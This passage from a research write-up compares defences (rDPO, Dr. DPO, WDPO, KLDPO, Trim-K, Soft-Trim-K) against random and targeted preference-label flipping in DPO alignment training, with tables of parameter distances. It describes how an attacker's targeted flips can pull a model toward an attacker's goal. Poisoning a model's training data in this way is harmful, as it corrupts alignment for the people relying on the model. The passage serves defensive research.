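rDPO did much better than either trimming rule against random flips, but when the flips were targeted, it produced a model almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. rDPO's correction makes every observed label push the model harder. At ε = 0.3, a label to which the model already gives a probability of 90% has a push of 0.85, compared with 0.1 in ordinary DPO. The stronger push offsets random flips, which weaken the overall signal without redirecting it much, but it also strengthens the attacker's signal when the flips all serve one goal.

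The parameter distances are consistent with this explanation. The attacker's target was 40.3 away from the clean parameters. Ordinary DPO ended up 30.7 away from them, while rDPO and Dr. DPO ended up 54 to 58 away, further than the target.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) designed Dr. DPO, a form of soft reweighting, for randomly swapped pairs in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. Each pair's weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), where ℓ is its loss, so pairs with a high loss count for less. At β′ = 1, the setting in this comparison, the weight is proportional to the probability the model gives to the label. Once the model starts to fit the flipped labels, correct labels that contradict them have a high loss and lose weight. Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO under all three attacks, although another value of β′ might have worked better.

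*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduced WDPO and KLDPO to address users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Their distances from the clean model hardly changed between attacks, and under targeted flips both were closer to it than the penalised trimming rules were. But they were almost as far from it without any flipped labels. In this implementation, WDPO also penalises distance from the reference model, which may explain much of its stability.

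### Beyond log-linear models

In a neural network, the effect of a flip on the gradient depends on the current parameters, so a score computed before training can become outdated. The loss may also lack the curvature that the guarantees require. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a very small network, with eight hidden units on top of frozen representations, but did not extend their proofs to it. They used 6,000 pairs from SHP and flipped 30% of the labels in a targeted attack. The table gives the average distance over three runs, again with 100 candidate answers.

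| Defence | Scores computed once | Scores recomputed every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | – |
| Trim-K | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Penalty alone | 0.141 | – |
| Penalty and Trim-K | 0.115 | 0.106 |
| Penalty and Soft-Trim-K | 0.128 | 0.122 |

The pattern was the same as in the log-linear model. Both rules made results worse without the penalty and better with it, and Soft-Trim-K had a smaller effect in both cases. Recomputing the scores helped slightly. On clean data with K wrongly set to 30%, the distance was 0.049 for Trim-K and 0.013 for Soft-Trim-K.

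Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, provide some evidence from a language model with about a billion parameters. They flipped preference labels either at random or where a reward model scored the two answers furthest apart, and measured how often the trained model preferred the right answer on clean test pairs. As in the smaller experiments, rDPO was the best method against random flips but not when the attacker chose the pairs. Dr. DPO did well against chosen flips at low rates, although it had done poorly in the log-linear tests. At higher rates, Jian and Yang's own method did best. It penalises large margins in favour of the observed label, which limits how confidently the model can learn any one preference.

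Jian and Yang did not test Trim-K or Soft-Trim-K. Applying either rule to all of a language model's parameters would take much more computation than in the log-linear case, because each score would require the gradients of both answers' probabilities, and the defender might have to recompute them as the model changed.
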